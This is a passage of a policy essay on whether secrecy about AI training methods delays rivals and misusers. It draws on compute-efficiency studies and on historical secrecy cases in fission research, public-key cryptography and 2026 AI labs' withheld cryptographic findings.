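Differences in compute could explain more than the four-month lag. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Effective compute at the leading labs is growing about fifteenfold a year, so a developer with the leader's methods but a tenth of its compute would be about ten months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to only a 2.5-fold difference in effective compute, which means something must be making up the remaining factor of four.

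Distillation is a likely candidate. Epoch's tentative guess is that it saves several-fold in compute, though not tenfold. If m is the advantage the leader gets from its secret methods, and d is what the follower gains from distillation and from concentrating on well-known tests, then

2.5 = 10 × m / d

The secret methods are worth nothing if d is 4 (m = 1), and as much as doubling the leader's compute if d is 8 (m = 2). The measured lag is four months in both cases, so we can't tell from it which value of d is correct.

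### Secret sauce in 809 models

Researchers can try to separate methods from compute by comparing many models at once. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and corrected them for guessing. They then estimated this equation:

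ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score as a fraction and c is its training compute. The term on the left is the log-odds of the score, which the researchers use because it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. β₀ is a constant. δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it measures progress shared by the whole field. ν is the same for all models from one developer and represents its "secret sauce". ε is everything else, such as how well a particular training run went.

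They estimated β at 0.79. Ten times as much compute would therefore raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. They could also convert any of the other effects into the amount of extra compute that would have achieved the same result:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

The period effect for the newest models is 0.69 relative to the oldest, which means that an average developer in late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than one in early 2023. This is a reduction of roughly 3.4-fold a year, close to older estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold a year. The difference may be partly because Mertens and colleagues count improvements specific to one developer separately.

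Those developer effects make Nvidia and Microsoft about 61 times as efficient as small developers, but DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same firm also varied widely. After adjustment for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Since a firm has access to all its own methods, something else must cause much of this spread. Some models may specialise in subjects that MMLU-Pro doesn't test, and some experiments may have gone badly. A firm may also have discovered methods partway through the period, and this regression can't separate such discoveries from luck.

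The name "secret sauce" is misleading because the developer effect includes good datasets, skilled engineers and access to strong models to learn from, whether or not the developer keeps them secret. Nvidia and Microsoft score high largely because of small open-weight models, whose methods they described in papers. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show that either had any advantage over small developers.

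### The frontier and the cheap followers

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain the improvement in the best model, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fall in the compute needed to pass a fixed score of 15 percent. Google's Flan-UL2 was the first model to pass that score, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with the least compute among major developers' models. The lower rows of the table give each factor's contribution to the change in log-odds.

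| | Best model | Smallest model above 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

At the frontier, extra compute explains more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 used its compute relatively inefficiently. The researchers attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier models' performance to compute. Among the small models, better methods explain all of the progress. Shared improvements and those specific to one developer contributed about equally. When small developers are included, the compute needed to reach 15 percent fell almost 8,000-fold.

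Keeping methods secret thus seems to matter less for who leads than for how cheaply others can follow. This makes secrecy more important for preventing misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack needs only a model that is good enough, not the world's best. Mertens and colleagues warn that cheaper models also lower costs for malicious actors, though not necessarily for the most advanced capabilities.

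The small-model figures probably overstate the compute savings. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a much larger model and training the result to imitate it. The 50-fold reduction appears to exclude the compute used to train the larger model. A follower can copy this procedure with little compute only if someone else has already trained a strong model and released its weights.

### Anthropic's contrary evidence

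Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the frontier, writing that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. An online post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this limit includes reinforcement learning. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much.

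Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of GPT-4's compute. Yet the model scores 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Better methods and data must account for most of that difference, possibly with help from distillation.

The two accounts differ partly because they cover different kinds of progress. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while reasoning. When they added the models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The Mertens study ends in March 2025 and its main analysis excludes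 these models, so it misses much of the progress Kaplan was describing.

Kaplan's figures show how much reinforcement learning can add. They include each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of these figures beside scores on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, well below the 149 of OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. The final frontier model that Mertens and colleagues chose was one OpenAI had improved mainly by making it larger, so it isn't surprising that compute explains so much of its score.

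They conflict more directly over how much compute closed labs used. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or how many tokens it was trained on, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates that imply about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 40 times the limit Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would still explain about 2.1 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds. But if outsiders generally overestimate closed labs' compute, the study underestimates how efficient those labs are, and therefore how much their secret methods may contribute.

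The researchers repeated their analysis without these estimates and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, for which they give 10²⁵·⁸ operations. The usual rule of thumb produces that figure when applied to all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 18 times less, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate of 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, which DeepSeek built from V3.

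On the corrected figure, DeepSeek used only about four times as much compute for V3 as Meta did for Llama 2 70B. With β unchanged, that difference would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds between the two models, not the 1.5 points that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change β, so finding out how much of the 80 to 90 percent remains would require a new regression. Kaplan's view therefore looks stronger for models since late 2024, although he was writing mostly about his own company and released few of the details behind his claim.

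Even if methods have driven recent progress, labs need compute to discover them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On both accounts, better methods also make existing capabilities much cheaper. At the sixfold yearly rate, a capability that costs $100 million would cost less than $3 million two years later.

### Who gains when a method becomes public

Epoch's April 2026 essay argues that published methods do little to help labs with less compute overtake the leaders, because the leaders can use them too. If both sides benefit equally, a lab with ten times the compute keeps that tenfold advantage.

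Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and a lab publishes a method that makes training three times as efficient.

| Who has the method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the follower | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Both | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the leader | 300 | 10 | 30 |

If the method is new to everyone and both labs adopt it, the ratio stays at 10, as Epoch argues. The follower would close much of the gap if the leader ignored the method. Epoch suggests that leading labs avoid risky changes because a failed training run costs them much more, so the leader might ignore it for a while. But leading labs read the research literature and are unlikely to ignore a threefold gain for long.

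The last row describes the situation that method secrecy is meant to preserve. The leader already has the method, and publishing it reduces the leader's advantage from 30-fold to 10-fold. Epoch's argument therefore shows that reading the leader's methods can't make up for having much less compute, but not that publication leaves the leader's position unchanged.

For misuse, the follower's own effective compute matters more than its ratio to the leader's. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 30 units of effective compute and the follower has 10. Once the method is public, the follower can reach that capability whether or not the leader adopts the method. Without the method, the follower would have to triple its compute, which takes about eight months if its compute grows fivefold a year. If other methods also triple its effective compute each year, it needs about five months. Secrecy could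 delay the follower's access to a dangerous capability by months even if it had no effect on who leads.

### Rival labs

Premise 4 holds best for rival labs, which already have chips, engineers and a working training system. SK Telecom, for example, built a very large model using methods published by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

Epoch points out that even a lab that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leading labs would keep improving in that time. Labs usually also have to experiment to get the method working. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so reading other labs' reports has not saved them most of the compute that research requires.

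Reasoning models may show how long even a rich lab can take to benefit fully from a published method. In a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch's index in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suspects that Anthropic was late to get the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic took most of a year after DeepSeek published R1 to get that benefit, even if it had built a basic reasoning model much sooner. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, in which case it is weak evidence of how fast methods spread.

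Rival labs also have to replace whatever the reports leave out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes only 3.7-fold. Since publishing labs describe their architectures fully and their data only vaguely, a rival may be getting the less valuable part. However, Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and some recipe improvements help much more in larger training runs.

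Some methods also require resources a rival can't easily buy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead through reinforcement learning based directly on feedback from their users. A rival with few users could be unable to apply such a method even with a full description of it.

### States

Many governments could afford a large training run, though far fewer have the chips and experienced engineers. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for V3's final run, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million, not counting research and failed experiments.

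China has the engineers, and its companies already train strong models, so premise 4 clearly holds for it. Its main shortage is chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. A published method that triples efficiency lets China do as much with its existing chips as it could have done with three times as many.

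Efficiency also affects whether governments could monitor each other's AI projects. backslashN was worried about Plan A, a proposed international arrangement under which developers would publish their methods while governments monitored every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a frontier model, a state could more easily hide a cluster big enough to do it, and each newly published method would further reduce the size needed.

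Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that Kaplan's limit covers most 2026 models but not all, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then give a threefold gain. A state that learned those methods would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, which is a lot of compute to hide, but a state without them would need three times as much.

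### Small groups

Premise 4 is mostly false for a small group that wants to train a model from scratch. With $100,000, the group could buy about 6 × 10²² operations at DeepSeek's price. A threefold efficiency gain from published methods would make these equivalent to 1.8 × 10²³ operations, around 5 percent of what DeepSeek used for V3. The gain may be smaller, since some methods work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵.

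Such a group can do much more by applying published post-training and inference methods to a model that somebody else has trained. Often it doesn't need to train anything. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

Training methods reach small groups mostly as finished models. A well-funded developer reads about a method, uses it to train a model and releases the weights. A small group can then use the model without understanding how it was trained. Keeping a method secret therefore protects against small groups only to the extent that it delays the well-funded developer.

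## Collective secrecy in nuclear physics and cryptography

Rival research groups have tried to keep discoveries secret before. Physicists tried when they learned that uranium might make a bomb, and British codebreakers tried with the mathematics that now protects online payments. Outsiders published the discoveries in both cases, immediately in physics and after more than three years in cryptography.

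### Szilard's appeal to Paris

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split and release more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In early 1939 physicists didn't yet know whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain such a chain reaction. If so, uranium could provide power and perhaps a bomb. Weart's 1976 history *Scientists with a secret*, based on letters and interviews, describes how a few physicists tried to keep the answer from Nazi Germany.

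Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind then. They also found secrecy alien to science. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea in New York in 1939.

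On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to withhold results on fission neutrons, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March the group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

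The only other group doing a similar experiment at the time was Fermi and Szilard's. They had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who asked the journal to hold the papers. Then they saw the French note. Secrecy had gained no time, because Joliot's group had published before the Columbia papers could have appeared. In the delay formula, T was smaller than L₀.

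The number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished, and it mattered more than what had already been published. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because Columbia could read his results while he couldn't read Columbia's. Closed AI labs can likewise read DeepSeek's papers while withholding their own methods, but DeepSeek has kept publishing.

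On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to withhold its future results, and Niels Bohr drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen. The organizers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

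Joliot refused. He and his colleagues believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They wanted money to develop nuclear power and feared losing it if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, or that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. An American news release had also led them to think the secret was already out, but the release was about neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are a harmless side effect. Szilard explained the difference, but on 7 April Joliot cabled "my opinion is to publish now".

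On 22 April *Nature* published the group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, had meanwhile decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans released their papers too.

All four premises of the futility objection were true that April. Joliot already had the result, he was willing to publish it, one paper in *Nature* reached everybody, and the readers could use it. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. A British physicist warned his own government. The French estimate of neutrons released per fission was also higher than the true figure of about 2.5. German physicists therefore read a more encouraging number than the one Szilard was trying to hide, Columbia's estimate of about two, which had made a chain reaction look barely possible.

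Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". That assessment is probably too generous if success means a long delay. Few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to detect fission neutrons, but physicists everywhere knew about fission by then. Weart's own list of unpublished discoveries shows that between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all concluded that a reactor could work if they found the right material to slow the neutrons.

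### The American journals fall silent

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. The US government had a uranium committee, but as late as April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings only suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists for the publications they gave up, since they had not yet established their reputations.

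In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. This was plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process. Voluntary secrecy failed here because the two physicists had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission, so they saw no reason to withhold it.

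By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, had on his own initiative asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others only to a limited number of researchers. He expected these to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government played no part in this, and the United States did not enter the war until well over a year later.

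Breit had a much easier task than Szilard. German troops were defeating France, and members of Joliot's group escaped to Britain, where scientists were already keeping such work secret. The war had stopped the most important foreign physicists from publishing, so Breit only had to persuade Americans, most of whom published in the same few journals. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Soviet physicists could still publish, but they didn't have the American results.

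The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared from American journals and correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, though it isn't clear whether the letter made a difference by itself, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Flerov could draw his conclusion because the Americans had published freely until 1940. Outsiders couldn't notice a similar change at an AI lab that has never published its main training methods.

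### What the graphite secret was worth

Breit's system also protected a measurement that became the most famous secret of the period, how few neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water works but was very scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get, and in the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to work. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side.

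In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite in Heidelberg and judged carbon unsuitable. The German programme relied on heavy water from then on and never had enough. Weart concludes that publishing the American value might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth give a different explanation in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data because both sides had used the same wrong figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. In the table, higher absorption is worse for a reactor. The last column expresses all impurities as the amount of boron that would absorb the same number of neutrons.

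| Material | Absorption in wartime reports (millibarns) | Corrected absorption | Impurities (parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American reactor graphite (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Bothe had overestimated the absorption, but the graphite was still bad enough that a German reactor built with it would have been impractically large. America's advantage came largely from an unusually pure petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania. American manufacturers also heated the graphite to about 3,000°C, and the American project had the highest wartime priority for the 250 tons it wanted. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of every kind of coke.

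Park and colleagues' findings make the secret look much less valuable, though they don't discuss secrecy themselves. Fermi's 1940 figure for pure carbon was 3.0 millibarns, matching what Werner Heisenberg had predicted in Germany the year before. If Bothe had read it, he might have suspected his graphite instead of carbon itself. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron only about three months after Bothe's experiment. The German army also knew about the impurity by the time of its February 1942 review, and rejected graphite because it thought purer material "practically impossible" to produce.

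The secret therefore probably kept German scientists from a correct diagnosis for less than a year. An encouraging result in 1940 might still have made them look harder for pure coke before the shortages worsened. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year, but that would not have been enough to build a reactor. On balance, the materials explanation is stronger. Premise 4 also fails here, because a reader who knew the secret would have lacked the means to use it, much as a small group can read DeepSeek's reports but can't buy the chips.

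Keeping Fermi's figure secret also hindered America's allies. British scientists followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water, and Weart thinks the figure could have led them to take a different approach.

### Public-key cryptography, found twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in an internal report that this wasn't necessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of it secret.

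In America, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a method for agreeing on a key in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical system, RSA, in April 1977 and described it in a technical memo that month.

RSA and Cocks's system are almost identical. In both, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, which others can't easily factor. In a small example, the primes 3 and 11 give the product 33. To send the number 4 with RSA, the sender raises it to a published power, such as 3, divides the result by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Cocks used the product itself as the power, and 4 to the 33rd power also leaves a remainder of 31. Anyone who knows the primes can work out the power that recovers the message, which here is 7, since 31 to the 7th power divided by 33 leaves a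 remainder of 4.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
| A practical system based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |

Secrecy delayed the practical system by 41 months, assuming that Cocks, if free to publish, would have written up his work as quickly as the Americans did. Conclusion A is false here, but Conclusion B holds up better. The Americans who published had never been part of the secret, so GCHQ could not have lengthened the delay by guarding its files more carefully. It would have had to persuade American academics to keep quiet about the idea, and it could hardly have asked without revealing that the idea was important.

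GCHQ released nothing, so outsiders had no product or test score to show them that public-key encryption was possible, and few academics were working on cryptography. In contrast, OpenAI's o1-preview showed that a reasoning method existed, and the public got one about four months later. The GCHQ case is therefore a better guide to training methods that leave no visible trace, such as a way of filtering data, than to reasoning models.

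Secrecy also slowed GCHQ's own work. Nearly four years passed between Ellis's report and Cocks's solution, because few mathematicians saw the problem. After Diffie and Hellman published much the same problem, three outsiders solved it within five months. A closed AI lab has many more researchers than GCHQ could assign to this problem, but it also slows its own progress to some extent when it restricts a promising idea to a small team.

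### Leaks from companies

GCHQ did not disclose its discovery until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks made it. Companies rarely keep secrets that long. Mansfield, whose survey supplied the 12-month leak time in the earlier model, also found that rivals generally learn of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They would therefore usually know about a three-year project well before it is finished.

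At the leak rate in that model, a secret has a 3 percent chance of lasting 41 months, as Cocks's did before RSA, and almost no chance of lasting 24 years. GCHQ evidently kept its secret far better than an ordinary company would, helped by secrecy laws, vetted staff and no need to impress customers.

AI labs are more like Mansfield's firms than like GCHQ, because their staff change employers and their products are public. But Mansfield's figures are four decades old, and they measure how fast information reaches rivals, not the public. They are therefore better evidence of how long a secret gives a lab an advantage over its rivals than of when a small company or a foreign government will learn it.

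### Two AI companies withhold an attack

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. Both companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

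The companies are hiding an attack on codes rather than a training method, but they face the same problem as Szilard, and outsiders again noticed the lack of publications. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, pointed out in October that a list of 376 mathematical papers from OpenAI included no cryptography. By late November people were speculating that labs were hiding dangerous results. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, accepted the missing papers as evidence but had doubts, arguing that AI had mostly been proving conjectures that mathematicians already believed, whereas breaking a code takes a new idea. The companies' announcement a week later confirmed the suspicion.

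Like Breit's committee, Anthropic withholds some results and releases others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that affected no systems in use. On 30 November, the company released four papers on the lattice mathematics behind newer encryption standards. Martin reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper gives a better attack for a future quantum computer, though it is far too slow to be practical, and that the other three support the standards' security.

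Even that release shows how hard it is to consult experts quietly. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that one of the many cryptographers who knew of the lattice result in advance posted a hash, or scrambled fingerprint, of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash normally can't be reversed, but another person used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched, which revealed the title before the paper came out.

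Knowledge of the more serious weaknesses has also spread beyond the two companies. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, saying that his firm had been briefed and giving advice about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies and the government coordinated their statements after a week of confusing warnings. Organisations won't replace their encryption without a reason, so the companies revealed part of the secret, that there is something to find, which also gave other laboratories a hint.

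The case supports premise 3. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading companies with models of similar strength, made the same kind of discovery, apparently within a few months of each other, so a third company could well do the same. They warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". But they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, and without dates, outsiders can't calculate how far apart the discoveries were. We also don't know how many other labs have found such weaknesses and kept quiet.

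This case is better evidence that two fierce competitors can both hold back a discovery. But neither had much to gain by publishing an attack that would harm its own customers, and both could consult the same government. Publishing a training method is more tempting because it brings a lab prestige and helps it recruit, while the harm is spread over many people and may never be traced to the paper. The restraint also became public only a few days before the companies announced it, so it doesn't yet show how long such an arrangement lasts.

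This secret only has to last until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. The two companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. At Mansfield's leak rate, a secret has a 56 percent chance of lasting the seven months to the end of June. Others could also rediscover it at about that time. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so if the companies had released their models on the day of the statement, open-weight models might have matched them by June or July. A Chinese lab's unreleased model could match them sooner. Organisations that take years to change their encryption probably won't finish before the secret is leaked or rediscovered.

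A few months' delay in publication helps when people can install a fix in that time, but no comparable fix exists for the risks of cheaper AI training. Developers and governments would have to use the delay for something else, such as safety research or better defences against misuse.

### How closely the cases match AI training methods

| | Groups able to find the secret | State backing for secrecy | Reasons to publish | Signs of success visible to outsiders |
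|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission neutrons, 1939 | Two doing the experiment, others able to follow | None | Priority, research money | None before publication |
| Fission research, 1940–42 | Programmes in several countries | War, then government projects | Scientific credit, which Breit promised later | A gap in the journals |
| Public-key cryptography, 1970–77 | GCHQ and a few American academics | Strong at GCHQ, none over the academics | Scientific credit | None |
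| Weaknesses in encryption, 2026 | At least two companies | US government involved | Prestige, outweighed by harm to customers | The companies announced them |
| AI training methods | Several companies in America and China | Partial, and divided between rival states | Prestige, recruits, users | Often a model anyone can test |

Collective secrecy is harder to arrange in AI today than it was in nuclear physics in 1939 or 1940, though the number of groups involved is closer to that of spring 1939 than to that of 1940. In 1939, Szilard and his friends needed only a handful of laboratories to agree and had personal connections to most of them, but one refusal was enough to defeat the effort. In 1940, Breit could work through a few journal editors. An AI company can publish a technical report on its own website without going through an editor.

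State backing for secrecy mattered in 1940 mainly because the physicists who might have published were in countries at war. In AI, the American government has influence over the closed labs, but the most important publishing labs are in China. American pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI would not stop DeepSeek from publishing, just as GCHQ's rules did not stop Diffie and Hellman.

Breit's promise of credit after the emergency would also be a weaker incentive for an AI company. A physicist could still be famous in 1946 for a 1940 discovery, but a training method may be obsolete within two years, and DeepSeek wants the respect and talent that immediate publication brings.

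How long a method can stay secret depends most on whether outsiders can see that it works. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, quotes former Manhattan Project scientists who argued in 1945 against keeping nuclear technology closed because there was "no secret to be kept". By then the world knew that a bomb worked, so physicists elsewhere could search for the remaining details with confidence. Rivals gain similar but weaker confidence whenever an AI company sells a model with a new ability. If a method gives them no such sign, the delay before they find it could be closer to GCHQ's three and a half years than to OpenAI's four months.

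## How many developers would have to stop publishing

According to conclusion B, secrecy produces a delay only if every near-frontier developer takes part. The number of developers depends on how long the delay should last. At a minimum, an agreement has to include every developer whose expected rediscovery time is shorter than the intended delay.

Suppose the aim is to keep new methods secret for a year. A publishing lab that needs four months on average to rediscover a method, roughly what DeepSeek needed after o1-preview, has a 95 percent chance of finding it within the year, again assuming the same chance every month. A lab that needs three years on average has only a 28 percent chance, so the others might decide to leave it out. But if ten such labs work independently, the chance that at least one finds the method within the year is 96 percent. A long delay therefore requires dealing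 with many slow developers as well as the few fast ones.

### Who publishes in December 2026

| Developer | Training methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly withheld | Withheld |
| OpenAI, Google | Mostly withheld | Withheld for flagships; some smaller models open |
| Meta | Detailed up to Llama 3, little since | Best models withheld; an older one open |
| Amazon | Few details for its Nova models | Ergo open |
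| Nvidia | Detailed reports and most of its data | Open |
| Ai2 | Reports, code and data | Open |
| DeepSeek | Detailed reports and much of its software | Open |
| Moonshot | Detailed reports and some software | Open, with conditions for large sellers |
| Alibaba | Detailed up to Qwen3, less on later flagships | Newest flagship withheld; smaller models open |
| Z.ai | Reports on earlier models, such as GLM-4.5 | Open |
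| MiniMax | Reports on earlier models, such as M1 | Mostly open |
| Xiaomi | Detailed report and some training environments | Open |
| ByteDance | Research papers, such as *DAPO* | Main Doubao models withheld |

Eight of these companies publish a substantial share of their methods and could plausibly match a leading lab's visible advance within a year: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Nvidia. This list is a judgement, because nobody has measured how long most of them take to rediscover a method. The closed labs would also have to continue disclosing little. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes more than anyone else but is probably too far behind to match an advance that quickly.

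Some publishers have recently become more open. According to *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a survey of new open models (Brand and Lambert, 2026), the best-ranked open-weight model in October came from Xiaomi, better known for its phones. Xiaomi released a detailed report with the model and some of the environments it had used for reinforcement learning, which other large developers rarely do. DeepSeek and Moonshot have withheld their training tasks, so a new publisher has started to fill one of the gaps in their reports. The same month, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the internal software it uses to run its models, although in 2025 it had decided against publishing its complete inference engine.

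### Meta and Alibaba

Meta was the most important American publishing lab until Llama 3. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Meta's strongest models are now Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both closed. A few days after announcing them, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers a model card, a description of the tests and the promise of a full evaluation report, but no report on training.

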